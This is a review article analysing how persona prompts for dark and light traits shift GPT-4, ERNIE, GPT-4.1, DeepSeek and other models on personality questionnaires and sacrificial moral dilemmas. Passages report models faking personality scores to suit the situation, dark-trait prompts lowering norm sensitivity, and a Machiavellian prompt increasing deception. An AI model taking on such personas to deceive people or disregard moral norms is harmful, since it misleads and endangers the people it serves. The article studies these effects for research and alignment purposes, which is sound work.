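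| Trait | GPT-4, set low | GPT-4, no prompt | GPT-4, set high | ERNIE, set low | ERNIE, no prompt | ERNIE, set high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 1.99 | 4.92 | 4.95 | 2.48 | 5.00 | 4.99 |
| Altruism | 2.60 | 4.63 | 4.67 | 2.53 | 4.77 | 4.97 |
| Kindness | 2.75 | 4.60 | 4.74 | 2.62 | 4.34 | 4.67 |
| Tolerance | 2.08 | 4.11 | 4.62 | 3.13 | 3.89 | 4.49 |
| Cruelty | 2.99 | 1.03 | 4.93 | 2.93 | 1.86 | 4.94 |
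| Hypocrisy | 2.53 | 1.13 | 4.60 | 2.97 | 2.53 | 4.56 |
| Slander | 1.80 | 1.00 | 4.88 | 1.79 | 1.02 | 4.63 |
| Treachery | 1.86 | 1.02 | 4.92 | 3.28 | 2.04 | 4.66 |

Both models scored higher on every trait when the prompt set it high than when the prompt set it low. The prompt condition accounted for 50 to 96 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the model and trait. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report that prompts for HEXACO traits also work.

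The prompts for good traits had little room to raise the scores. GPT-4 scored 4.92 on integrity with no prompt and 4.95 when told to be high in it, which was not a significant difference. Altruism did not rise significantly either. Only tolerance rose by as much as half a point.

This starting point is unusual by human standards. The 370 people in the second study by Jiao and colleagues averaged 4.11 on integrity and only 3.48 on altruism. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and considerate, so an unprompted model already describes itself much as a light persona would. Experiments that compare a light persona with the baseline should therefore find a small difference, which would not mean that the model is bad at playing good characters.

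A light prompt could also make the model more scrupulous without noticeably raising its questionnaire score, because the score is already close to the maximum of 5. The model's answers to the dilemmas might still show the improvement. Scores had much more room to fall when a prompt lowered the good traits. Setting integrity low cut GPT-4's score by almost three points, so the good-personality prompts could mostly just make the model less good.

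### Characters who were not supposed to be cruel

GPT-4 scored 1.03 on cruelty with no prompt, but 2.99 when the prompt set cruelty low. Telling the model not to be cruel seems to have made it more cruel. Both models also scored higher on every other evil trait when the prompt set that trait low than with no prompt.

One possible explanation is that mentioning cruelty at all, even to rule it out, makes cruel answers more likely. Another is that the rest of the prompt is responsible. The second study by Jiao and colleagues paired each level of one trait equally often with each level of the others. The first study may have done the same, since its number of runs fits a design with 50 runs for each of 16 characters. If it did, only one in eight of the characters low in cruelty was also low in the other evil traits. The other seven were hypocritical, slanderous, treacherous or some combination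 of these.

The spread of the scores supports the second explanation. Their standard deviation was 1.32 when cruelty was set low, compared with 0.14 without a prompt and 0.34 when cruelty was set high. If the mere mention of cruelty were responsible, it should have affected all eight characters about equally, and they should all have scored around 3.

A simple model shows how well the other traits could account for both the average and the spread. Suppose that a character low in all four evil traits scores 1.03, the same as GPT-4 with no prompt, and that each of the other three traits adds a fixed amount to the cruelty score when it is set high. On average, 1.5 of the three are high. Each must then add about 1.3 points to bring the average up to 2.99:

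- no other evil trait high (one character): 1.03
- one high (three characters): 2.34
- two high (three characters): 3.64
- all three high (one character): 4.95

These differences alone would give a standard deviation of 1.13, most of the observed 1.32. The fit is good but isn't proof, because other patterns could produce the same two numbers. The published averages pool all eight characters, but comparing the scores of the character that was low in everything with those of the other seven would settle the question.

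The explanation also makes sense psychologically. Among the 370 human participants, cruelty correlated at 0.49 with hypocrisy, 0.43 with slander and 0.57 with treachery. People with those three traits therefore tend to be cruel as well, and a model trained on human writing may have answered as a typical villain would. The correlations also fit the idea that a single dark disposition underlies all the dark traits.

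The ties between evil traits in people don't explain everything, however. Treachery is almost as closely tied to the other traits as cruelty is, yet GPT-4 scored only 1.86 on treachery when the prompt set it low. The effect also ran in only one direction. Characters high in cruelty averaged 4.93, although seven out of eight were low in at least one other evil trait, so the word "high" seems to have outweighed the rest of the prompt.

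A character with a "low" setting in these experiments can therefore still be harmful. GPT-4's scores differ by 1.94 points between the high and low cruelty settings, but by 3.90 points between the high setting and no prompt. Comparing only the high and low settings would make the prompt's effect look about half as large as it is. An experimenter who wants a character without dark traits should set all of those traits low or use no persona prompt.

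### What a passed check proves

Human experiments use manipulation checks to catch participants who missed or ignored the instructions, and the check here does the same for the model. If GPT-4 had scored 1.03 on cruelty after being told to be cruel, we could have learned nothing about cruel characters from its answers to the dilemmas.

But the test is easy to pass when its questions resemble the prompt. A model that has just been told it is cruel, ruthless and inhumane can rate itself as very cruel by repeating the prompt. A stronger test would use situations that never mention the trait.

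*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) used a test with about 1,000 everyday situations for each of the three Dark Triad traits. Each situation comes with four possible responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. The score is the share of situations in which the model picks a high-trait response.

Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, first took the test with an assurance that the answers were private and nobody would judge them. They then took it again with different introductions. In one, the model was applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre. In another, it was a candidate to lead a reorganization that would hurt employees. None of the introductions told the model how to answer, but most models became less Machiavellian and narcissistic when applying to the treatment centre, and most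 became more so when applying for the leadership job.

Popa and colleagues then told the models outright to project "a ruthless strategic profile" for the leadership job. Most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. A model that had chosen the Machiavellian response in 10 percent of situations, for example, would now choose it in over 80 percent. Narcissism rose even though the instruction did not mention vanity or a need for admiration, which is further evidence that prompting a model for one dark trait also brings out others.

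The experiment also had court versions, in which the scores rose less. Popa and colleagues conclude that models respond more strongly to job settings than to legal ones. But the difference may come from the role rather than the setting. The explicit court instruction was to appear seriously psychologically impaired, and an impaired defendant has no particular reason to be manipulative or vain.

GPT-4.1's results need particular caution because, under the explicit instructions, it gave no usable answer to between 37 and 61 percent of the items, mostly in the court version. The rate for most other models stayed below 3 percent. The answers GPT-4.1 did give showed some of the largest increases of any model, but its score covers only those answers, so a check that ignores the refusals would overstate how fully it took on the role.

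Human test-takers also fake their answers, which is a serious problem when an employer wants to know what an applicant is really like. Faking matters less in a persona experiment, where the model is supposed to play a character. But it still means that a score applies only to a model with a particular prompt in a particular situation. A model that shows the intended personality on a questionnaire might not show it in a dilemma about a hospital and a contagious virus.

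Scores also depend on the test. In the study by Popa and colleagues, most models rarely chose a psychopathic response when nothing was at stake. But when Kratzke and colleagues tested 12 models with the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire of 27 statements rated from 1 to 5, the models averaged 2.26 on psychopathy, slightly above the human norm of 2.16. They scored below the human norm on Machiavellianism (2.81 against 3.20) and above it on narcissism (3.13 against 2.83).

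The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the contrast. Their baselines also differed. Kratzke and colleagues told the model to answer as a "human", so its human-like score is not very surprising. That instruction is itself a persona, and they don't claim that the baseline shows how a model behaves without one.

Their religious personas show another way to misread a passed check. Compared with the plain "human", all six religious labels lowered scores on all three dark traits. The Buddhist persona, for example, scored 1.56 on psychopathy instead of 2.26. Personas raised without religion and personas defined by gender showed almost no change. The word "Buddhist" doesn't mention remorse or impulsiveness, but it would have passed the check as a prompt for low psychopathy. Kratzke and colleagues think the label evokes general norms about how a religious person should behave.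 The questionnaire can't distinguish such a stereotype from a specific change in psychopathy.

Some models often change their answer when asked the same question again. Kratzke and colleagues asked every question 100 times. On average, Mistral Medium gave its most common answer 93 percent of the time and EuroLLM 22b only 57 percent (choosing at random among five options would give about 20 percent). Asking models to reason before answering made little difference overall, but it considerably lowered the scores of one small model, Ministral3 Mini.

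Popa and colleagues also review earlier evidence against giving human questionnaires to models. Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, or reordering the answer options, produced substantially different scores in ChatGPT and Llama models. Tom Sühr and colleagues found that models often agree with contradictory statements, such as being both an extravert and an introvert. When a questionnaire scores such statements in opposite directions, a model that agrees with both gets a middle score, which looks like a moderate personality but only reflects the model's tendency to agree.

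These problems matter less for the large differences in the check by Jiao and colleagues than for small ones, such as the 0.03 points between GPT-4's integrity scores with and without a prompt. A jump from 1.03 to 4.93 is too large for the order of the options to explain, and a model that agreed with everything would not score near the bottom without a prompt and near the top with one.

It is harder to establish whether a model acts in line with its description of itself. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a dissociation between language models' self-descriptions and their behavior. People's questionnaire answers also predict their conduct only loosely, but those answers draw on a lifetime of observing their own behavior. A model given a persona prompt has no past behavior as that character to draw on, only the prompt's few sentences and whatever it learned about such people in training.

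ERNIE shows how wide the gap can be between how a model describes itself and the moral choices it makes. When the prompt set cruelty high, ERNIE rated itself 4.94 on cruelty and easily passed the check, so it had not simply ignored the prompt. Yet its moral choices stayed much the same. In the second study by Jiao and colleagues, its norm sensitivity in the dilemmas was almost unrelated to the level of any evil trait (correlations between −0.03 and 0.07).

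## What dark and light prompts do to norm sensitivity and action preference

Jiao and colleagues found that ERNIE's norm sensitivity was unchanged in an experiment comparing the moral choices of both models, in character, with those of 370 people. They ran each model 208 times with good-trait prompts and 208 times with evil-trait prompts. They scored all the answers with the CAN algorithm.

| Score | People | GPT-4, good traits | GPT-4, evil traits | ERNIE, good traits | ERNIE, evil traits |
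|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (consequences) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| N (norms) | 0.31 | 0.39 | −0.21 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| A (action) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

With good-trait prompts, GPT-4 came close to the people on all three scores, and none of the differences was significant. With evil-trait prompts, its norm sensitivity was 0.60 lower, which put it below zero. Its sensitivity to consequences was the same, and its overall rate of action was 0.05 higher. ERNIE's scores differed by no more than 0.01 between the two kinds of prompt. Under both, it was more than three times as sensitive to consequences as the people.

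These averages and the published rate for trolley-like dilemmas are enough to calculate how often each group accepted each of the four kinds of act. C + N is the gap in acceptance rates between acts that the norm and the consequences both support and acts that both oppose. C − N is the gap between forbidden acts that do more good than harm and required acts that do more harm than good. Rounding in the published scores could put the resulting percentages off by about two points.

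| Kind of dilemma | People | GPT-4, good traits | GPT-4, evil traits | ERNIE, good traits | ERNIE, evil traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, beneficial | 41% | 36% | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| Forbidden, costly | 22% | 17% | 52% | 2% | 1% |
| Required, beneficial | 71% | 76% | 51% | 100% | 99% |
| Required, costly | 54% | 55% | 30% | 41% | 40% |

GPT-4 accepted forbidden acts 35 percentage points more often under the evil-trait prompts than under the good-trait prompts, and it accepted required acts 25 points less often. Both differences were the same size whether or not the act did more good than harm.

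This character accepted forbidden acts more often than required ones, whereas a character that merely ignored norms would accept both equally often. It would be more willing to give the infected student the drug that kills her than to send her for the treatment that saves her, even if the balance of benefits and harms were the same. It accepted acts that the norm and the consequences both support about as often as acts that both oppose (51 and 52 percent), because its leaning towards beneficial acts (0.20) and its leaning away from what norms require (0.21) nearly cancelled out.

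### Where the "utilitarian" choices came from

The top row shows U, the rate of utilitarian choices that an ordinary trolley experiment would measure. For GPT-4 it was 36 percent under good-trait prompts and 71 percent under evil-trait prompts, a difference of 0.35. The formula U = A + C/2 − N/2 divides this difference into its sources. The fall of 0.60 in norm sensitivity (N) contributed 0.30, the rise of 0.05 in action preference (A) contributed 0.05, and concern for the greater good (C) contributed nothing. Lower norm sensitivity therefore accounts for about six-sevenths of the apparent increase in utilitarian choices.

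Trolley problems alone can make characters with different morals look similar. With good-trait prompts, ERNIE accepted 67 percent of the trolley-like acts, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's rate with evil-trait prompts (p = .93). But ERNIE accepted about 2 percent of the forbidden acts that did more harm than good, while GPT-4's characters accepted about half. ERNIE's trolley rate was 26 points above the human rate, mostly because of its high sensitivity to consequences (22 points). GPT-4's was 30 points above the human rate, mostly because of its low sensitivity to norms (26 points).

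The two rates also depend on different things from run to run. Under evil-trait prompts, GPT-4's trolley rate correlated at −0.96 with its norm sensitivity and at only 0.25 with its sensitivity to consequences. For ERNIE, the correlation with consequences was 0.90. Among the human participants, the rate correlated more strongly with norm sensitivity (−0.82) than with sensitivity to consequences (0.49). The same problem arises in other experiments on language models. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which examines whether models become more utilitarian in groups, uses the CNI questionnaire to separate concern for outcomes from weaker norms and from a general tendency to act.

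When the norm and the consequences agreed, ERNIE accepted nearly every act they supported and almost none they opposed, so its answers could vary much only in dilemmas where the two conflicted. In those dilemmas, following the consequences more often meant following the norm less often, which explains why ERNIE's C and N correlated at −0.86 or stronger across runs.

In the dilemmas where norm and consequences agreed, a good-trait prompt had little room to improve ERNIE's answers, but an evil-trait prompt had plenty of room to worsen them. The limited room for improvement therefore doesn't explain why ERNIE failed to play an evil character. A cruel character could have refused a harmless rescue or accepted a pointless killing, but ERNIE did either only about 1% of the time.

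### What the averages mix together

Most of the 208 "evil" runs did not have a character high in all four evil traits. Each trait was high in only half the runs, whatever the settings of the others. The number of runs fits an equal division among the 16 possible characters. If Jiao and colleagues divided them this way, only 13 "evil" runs had a character high in all four traits, and another 13 had a character low in all of them. Likewise, half of the "good" runs had a character low in integrity.

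The difference between 0.39 and −0.21 therefore compares two mixtures, and it understates how far the prompts could move GPT-4. The correlations between trait settings and scores can be used to separate the mixtures. When exactly half the runs have a trait set high, the average score of that half differs from the overall average by the correlation times the standard deviation of the score. For cruelty, the correlation with N was −0.61 and the standard deviation of N was 0.63, so the high-cruelty runs averaged 0.38 below the overall −0.21 and the low-cruelty runs 0.38 above it.

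The table applies this calculation to the most influential trait on each side.

| GPT-4 runs | N | A | Trolley-like acts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-trait prompts, integrity high | 0.73 | 0.43 | 11% |
| Good-trait prompts, integrity low | 0.05 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Evil-trait prompts, cruelty low | 0.17 | 0.47 | 45% |
| Evil-trait prompts, cruelty high | −0.59 | 0.55 | 95% |

The characters high in integrity and the characters high in cruelty differ by 1.32 in norm sensitivity, more than twice the difference between the published averages. In the middle rows, the "good" character with low integrity was less sensitive to norms than the "evil" character with low cruelty, the opposite of what their labels suggest. One trait's setting predicts GPT-4's answers better than whether the character was "good" or "evil".

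The cruel characters accepted 84 percentage points more of the trolley-like acts than the characters high in integrity. Dividing the effect again for this sharper comparison gives a similar result, although consequences now play a small part. Norms account for about 66 of those points, the overall rate of action for about 12, and consequences for roughly 5. Consequences contribute because GPT-4's choices depended less on them when the prompt set integrity high (C of about 0.11 instead of 0.29).

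Adding up the separate effects of the four evil traits gives a norm sensitivity (N) of about −1.09 for a character high in all four, but N can't go below −1. The same calculation for a character high in all four good traits gives 1.10, above the maximum of 1. The effects must therefore weaken as they accumulate. For example, making a character treacherous changes N less if the character is already very cruel. The averages for high and low cruelty don't depend on this addition, so they are more reliable than these sums.

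The trait settings also explain why GPT-4's scores varied so much. Under evil-trait prompts, the standard deviation of its N scores was 0.63, nearly twice the 0.33 for people. The four settings were uncorrelated, so adding their squared correlations with N gives the share of the variation they account for, which was 62 percent under evil-trait prompts and 57 percent under good-trait prompts. Most of GPT-4's variation was therefore a response to the instructions rather than random inconsistency. ERNIE's scores varied very little, and the settings accounted for only 6 percent of that variation under good-trait prompts and 1 percent under evil-trait prompts.

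Some traits mattered much more than others. Besides the −0.61 for cruelty, the correlations with norm sensitivity were −0.41 for slander, −0.25 for treachery and −0.13 for hypocrisy. Among the light traits, they were 0.63 for integrity, 0.29 for tolerance, 0.26 for kindness and 0.13 for altruism. Altruism may have mattered little because the prompt defines it as sacrificing one's own interests for others, while in most dilemmas of this type the person harmed is someone else.

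The significance tests make these results look more general than they are. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in N between GPT-4's two conditions runs from 0.43 to 0.76, but the test treats the 208 runs in each condition as independent. The runs appear to come from only 16 characters, all described in the same wording, so the interval is a poor guide to how another description of an evil character would affect N.

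### The same traits in people

The 370 people filled in questionnaires about the same eight traits. Their total evil score correlated at −0.24 with norm sensitivity and at 0.04 with the overall rate of action, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their total good score correlated at 0.10 with norm sensitivity, just short of significance, and at −0.06 with action. GPT-4 therefore matched people in the direction of the link between evil traits and norm sensitivity. In their review of studies in people, Gawronski and Ng also report that psychopathy is linked to lower norm sensitivity.

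The traits also ranked partly the same in GPT-4 as in people. In both, integrity was the good trait most closely tied to norm sensitivity (0.19 in people, with the others at 0.08 or below), and hypocrisy was the weakest of the evil traits. But cruelty, slander and treachery had almost equal influence in people (−0.24, −0.22 and −0.22), whereas in GPT-4 cruelty had more than twice the influence of treachery.

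Jiao and colleagues conclude that good personality plays a larger part than evil personality in how well the models match people, and that integrity matters most. This conclusion is about resemblance to people, not how strongly each trait influences the models. In GPT-4, integrity and cruelty had almost equally strong but opposite influences on norm sensitivity (0.63 and −0.61).

GPT-4's correlations are larger than the human ones partly because the prompts put half the runs at each end of a trait, while most people cluster near the bottom of the evil scale (average 1.74 out of 5, standard deviation 0.46). A fairer comparison uses the scores themselves. Among the people, N was about 0.17 lower for each extra point on the evil scale. Extending this line to the top of the scale, far beyond nearly everyone in the sample, gives an N of about −0.25.

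GPT-4's cruel characters averaged −0.59, well past the human trend, even though each of the other evil traits was low in half of them. Some of this gap comes from the prompt, which asks for someone more evil than almost anybody who filled in the questionnaire. The human trend line may also be too shallow, because errors in measuring people's traits weaken the link between those traits and their choices, whereas the experimenter knows exactly what the prompt said.

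The less extreme characters look much more human. GPT-4's "evil" characters with low cruelty had an N of about 0.17. Among the students in Hunan described earlier, the 20% who scored highest in psychopathy had an N of 0.16. The samples and questionnaires differ, so the close agreement is partly luck. But it suggests that a prompt combining dark traits with some restraint might produce answers closer to a callous person's than a prompt that makes every trait extreme.

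### Whether the prompts change readiness to act

A "higher action preference" could mean that a model acts more often with a dark persona than with a light one, or that it acts more often than people do. GPT-4 did both. Its rate of action under evil-trait prompts was 0.05 above its rate under good-trait prompts and 0.04 above the human rate. ERNIE's rate was about 0.06 above the human rate under both kinds of prompt, so its higher action preference was not due to a dark persona.

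GPT-4's increase in A is small, but a fall in norm sensitivity alone does not explain it. Such a fall can raise A if the respondent already prefers action. Under the good-trait prompts, GPT-4 leaned slightly towards inaction, with an A of 0.46 and a preference for inaction (I in the CNI model) of about 0.60. If its norm sensitivity had fallen to zero and nothing else had changed, A would have dropped to about 0.42.

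A close link between norm sensitivity (N) and action preference (A) in GPT-4's runs better explains at least part of the increase. Their correlation was −0.69 under evil-trait prompts, while in people the two were unrelated (−0.02). Whichever trait the prompt changed, A moved in the opposite direction from N and usually about a tenth as far. For example, setting cruelty high lowered N by 0.77 and raised A by 0.08, while setting integrity high raised N by 0.68 and lowered A by 0.07.

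Such a steady ratio suggests one change rather than two. If an evil persona weakened the rule against doing harm slightly more than it weakened the duty to help, the increase in forbidden acts would be larger than the drop in required ones. The model's overall rate of action would then rise without any general preference for action. GPT-4 showed this pattern, gaining 35 points on forbidden acts and losing 25 on required ones. This explanation also fits the ordinary meaning of cruelty, which is mainly doing harm, usually by acting, and only secondarily neglecting to help.

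Holding C and N constant, as Gawronski and Ng advise, reduces the link between cruelty and action from 0.49 to about 0.15, and the link between integrity and action from −0.50 to about −0.14. The remaining links are weak, so there is little sign of a separate effect on action preference. This check can't rule one out, because the persona changed both scores at once.

Jiao and colleagues included a persona prompt with every dilemma, so we cannot tell whether the evil-trait prompts made GPT-4 more active than usual or the good-trait prompts made it less active. Other research gives some idea of how chatbots answer without a dark or light persona. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked several models to predict or advise on people's decisions in 22 realistic dilemmas and compared their answers with those of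 285 Americans.

Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people in these. The other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules. There, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, which psychologists call omission bias. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), they did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so this was a general preference for inaction rather than respect for prohibitions. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

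In a second experiment with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found another bias. Most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" however the question was put, so rewording it could reverse their advice. Both biases reappeared in a third experiment with 491 people, which used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. The biases did not appear in the version trained only to predict text, or in Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments. Both appeared in the version its developer had trained to be a chatbot, so they probably come from that training.

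This could also explain GPT-4's increase. If chatbot training makes a model reluctant to act, a persona that departs from the usual chatbot manner might simply reduce that reluctance. The evil character would then be closer to an ordinary person in its willingness to act, not unusually eager. Jiao and colleagues' human rate of 0.47 lies between GPT-4's two rates, which is consistent with this explanation. ERNIE doesn't fit the general pattern, since it acted more often than people under both prompts, but Cheung and colleagues didn't test ERNIE and used different dilemmas.

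The tendency to answer "no" is a more serious problem for measuring action preference. In the standard dilemmas, "yes" always means acting, so if a model says "no" ten percentage points too often, all four of its action rates fall by ten points. C and N are differences between rates, so the bias cancels out of both, but A falls by the full 0.10. That is twice the difference between GPT-4's good and evil characters. An experimenter could separate this bias from a preference for inaction by wording half the questions so that "no" means acting.

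The presentation of the options can matter too. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements were very sensitive to changes as trivial as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about how closely models match people are untenable. If both personas face the same format, a constant bias cancels out when they are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with people. ERNIE's 0.06 above the human rate is therefore weaker evidence than the 0.60 difference in GPT-4's norm sensitivity.

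### GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek with the Dark Tetrad

In a 2026 paper in *Ethics & Behavior*, a team led by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli made a similar comparison with newer models and with the dark and light traits that Western psychologists use. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes the results in his Beautiful Minds essay *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*. His account is second-hand, and he has a stake in the subject because he and his colleagues created the Light Triad scale that the team used.

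The team compared 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. They told the models to be, for example, highly Machiavellian, deeply narcissistic or profoundly humane, and explained how each trait differs from the others. They scored the answers with the CNI model.

Human participants with higher total dark-trait scores were less sensitive to moral norms, while those with higher total light-trait scores were more sensitive. Among the individual traits, Machiavellianism and sadism were linked to lower norm sensitivity, and Kantianism to higher. The British study described earlier also linked sadism to lower norm sensitivity, but found no separate link for Machiavellianism or any light trait. The results for total scores are therefore more consistent across the two samples than those for individual traits.

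The models reproduced the direction of these differences. A dark prompt lowered norm sensitivity and a light prompt raised it. DeepSeek responded to the prompts, while ERNIE, another Chinese model, had hardly responded at all, so a model's origin can't fully explain ERNIE's result, though Kaufman doesn't report the two models separately.

The size of the effect was much less like what is seen in people. The dark characters' norm sensitivity was close to zero, and Kaufman calls their answers rigid and cartoonish. His claim that no actual human being scores this way is too strong if taken literally. Among the 370 people tested by Jiao and colleagues, norm sensitivity averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.33. If the scores followed a normal curve, about one person in six scored below zero, in many cases by chance. A whole set of responses averaging near zero is much more unusual.

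An N near zero is also ambiguous in the CNI model, because N cannot be negative. Fitting the model to GPT-4's four rates under evil-trait prompts would give an N of 0, a C of 0.20 and an I of about 0.49. The character would seem indifferent to norms and equally willing to act or not, although its CAN score shows that it went against norms. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek may have ignored norms, or they may have defied them as GPT-4 did. Comparing how often they acted when norms required it and when norms forbade it would distinguish the two.

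The other main result is that the models' four dark characters gave essentially the same pattern of answers, and so did their three light ones. Kaufman describes this as one generic bad person and one generic good person. The same limit could be hiding differences among the dark characters, because if they all defy norms, but to different degrees, the CNI model will give each of them an N near zero. It can't explain why the light characters were alike too, since their norm sensitivity was high enough to vary in both directions.

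It is unclear how much the characters should have differed. Kaufman says that a real Machiavellian and a real narcissist reach different answers to the same dilemma, but the evidence from people is less clear, since the British study could isolate only the effect of sadism. The strongest evidence against the models concerns narcissism, which is the mildest dark trait and wasn't among those that predicted lower norm sensitivity in Wubuli's human sample. The models are therefore probably wrong to portray a narcissist as disregarding norms as completely as a sadist.

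GPT-4 did distinguish between traits in the experiment by Jiao and colleagues, where cruelty had a far larger effect than hypocrisy. That experiment used different traits and stated each character's level on all four, so the prompt specified whether a cruel character was also honest or loyal. If a prompt contains only "highly Machiavellian", the model has to fill in the rest of the personality. Testing Dark Tetrad characters with a high or low level stated for every trait would show whether the extra information makes them less alike.

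On action, Kaufman reports a result only for people. Those with more faith in humanity were more ready to act, which he explains by saying that someone who trusts others is more likely to step in. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, GPT-4's characters acted less often when the prompt set integrity, kindness or tolerance high. Faith in humanity is a different trait, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But the human result gives no reason to expect a kind character to hold back and a cruel one to act, as GPT-4's answers would suggest.

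Wubuli's team says the models have "only a preliminary simulation capacity" but could help predict the direction of an effect before researchers collect data from people. For norm sensitivity, results from GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek would have led to the correct prediction, while ERNIE's would have provided no basis for one. GPT-4's results would also have suggested a link between action preference and evil traits, which Jiao and colleagues did not find among 370 people.

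## Whether the effect carries over to other moral tasks

Jiao's and Wubuli's teams both measured moral choice with CNI-type dilemmas. If a dark prompt really reduces a model's sensitivity to moral norms, the change should also appear when the model faces other dilemmas, divides money or rates moral principles. Several experiments have used such tasks, but only some tested traits close to the dark and light ones.

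### HEXACO prompts and sixty dilemmas

The closest of these is *Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team as the GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0 experiment. The team gave HEXACO traits to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5. Newer models had replaced all three by the time the paper appeared.

Each prompt is a single sentence in Chinese that sets only one of six personality dimensions: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness or Openness to Experience. The prompt for high Honesty-Humility describes the model as a character with traits such as honesty, fairness, sincerity, modesty and a lack of greed, and the low version describes it as a character without these traits. High Agreeableness means forgiving, gentle, easygoing and patient, and high Conscientiousness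 means disciplined, diligent, perfectionist and careful.

Li and colleagues checked the prompts in two ways. The models answered a HEXACO questionnaire and wrote short first-person stories that had to show the character's personality without naming it. Fifteen psychology students, who didn't know that a model had written the stories, rated how strongly each one expressed the trait. The stories are the better test because a model can't simply repeat the prompt in them, but each average rating covers only three stories.

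The two checks gave different results for ERNIE 3.5. On the questionnaire, its Honesty-Humility score was 3.68 out of 5 with the low prompt and 4.21 with the high one, which was not a significant difference. The students rated its stories 1.67 and 4.13. Its answers to the dilemmas also differed greatly between the two prompts, so anyone who relied on the questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the prompt had failed. ERNIE 4.0, by contrast, passed the questionnaire check, but its moral choices stayed the same.

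The 60 dilemmas all ask whether to sacrifice one person to save a larger number. The death is a side effect of the rescue in 30 of them and the means of rescue in the other 30. In half of each kind, the person deciding is among those saved. Li and colleagues put every dilemma to every character in a separate conversation, for a total of 6,480 conversations. They also gave the dilemmas to 215 people in China, who filled in the HEXACO questionnaire a day later. They then compared the people who scored in the top and bottom 27 percent on each trait.

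The table shows the percentage of dilemmas in which each group accepted the sacrifice, first with the trait low and then with it high.

| Trait | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | ERNIE 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 51 → 45 | 99 → 27 | 97 → 13 | 100 → 45 |
| Agreeableness | 44 → 54 | 98 → 30 | 74 → 15 | 95 → 53 |
| Conscientiousness | 50 → 55 | 68 → 47 | 28 → 19 | 83 → 67 |
| Extraversion | 44 → 59 | 26 → 56 | 17 → 32 | 88 → 88 |
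| Emotionality | 48 → 51 | 36 → 51 | 26 → 8 | 58 → 89 |
| Openness | 47 → 64 | 47 → 46 | 34 → 19 | 49 → 73 |

All three models accepted fewer sacrifices when the prompt set Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness or Conscientiousness high. Honesty-Humility had by far the largest effect on GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, and a slightly larger effect than Agreeableness on GPT-3.5.

Only Honesty-Humility had an effect in the same direction in people and all three models. Extraversion had an effect in the same direction in people and the two GPT models, but no effect on ERNIE 3.5. Agreeable people accepted more sacrifices than disagreeable people, and conscientious people accepted more than careless people. Li and colleagues had predicted the reverse for both people and models.

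The human differences are less certain than they look from the p values. Li and colleagues averaged each group's answers and treated the 60 dilemmas as the sample, so the tests show that a difference holds across dilemmas, not that it would hold for other people. With only about 58 people in each group, the 6-point difference for Honesty-Humility could be due to chance if, for example, individual acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The match on that trait is still credible because people high in Honesty-Humility were also more sensitive to norms in the German and American studies described earlier.

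A greedy character's wish to save its own life can't explain much of the effect. The sacrifice saves the character in only half of the 60 dilemmas, and GPT-4 accepted 97 percent of all the sacrifices with the low Honesty-Humility prompt. It must therefore have accepted at least 94 percent of the 30 that saved only other people.

### Aligning a model through its personality

Li and colleagues propose using personality prompts to align models' behavior with human values. They recommend prompts for high Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, which some personality psychologists group into a broader trait called Stability.

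The proposal is attractive partly because few people object to an honest and fair assistant, whereas people disagree across cultures and over time about whose values a model should follow. Psychologists have found the same six HEXACO dimensions in more than a dozen languages, so these dimensions are less tied to one culture than most lists of virtues. A personality might also guide a model in situations that no list of rules anticipated. The method is easy to apply because it needs no further training or human ratings of the model's answers, and researchers can check it with established questionnaires.

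Li and colleagues review other research that found similar effects outside sacrificial dilemmas. Prompts for Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness reduced bias in the text that models wrote, and a Machiavellian prompt increased deception. Honesty-Humility in particular seems to affect several kinds of conduct that nearly everyone cares about.

The dilemmas are weak support for the proposal, because a model that accepts fewer sacrifices is not necessarily making better choices. Philosophers disagree about whether to kill one person to save five, and a model that refused in all 60 cases would get the lowest possible utilitarian score without weighing anything. It might be biased against intervening, or tend to say "no", as Cheung and colleagues found that several chatbots do.

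Li and colleagues treat the models' utilitarian leanings as a risk because people don't share them. By that standard, the prompts should bring a model's choices closer to people's, but for GPT-4 they did not. The dilemma experiment had no condition without a persona. The prompts for Emotionality, Extraversion and Openness contain little about morality, so the table uses the average result for these three prompts as a rough baseline and compares it with the results for Honesty-Humility.

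| Model | Low Honesty-Humility | Average of the three other traits | High Honesty-Humility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99% | 44% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 23% | 13% |
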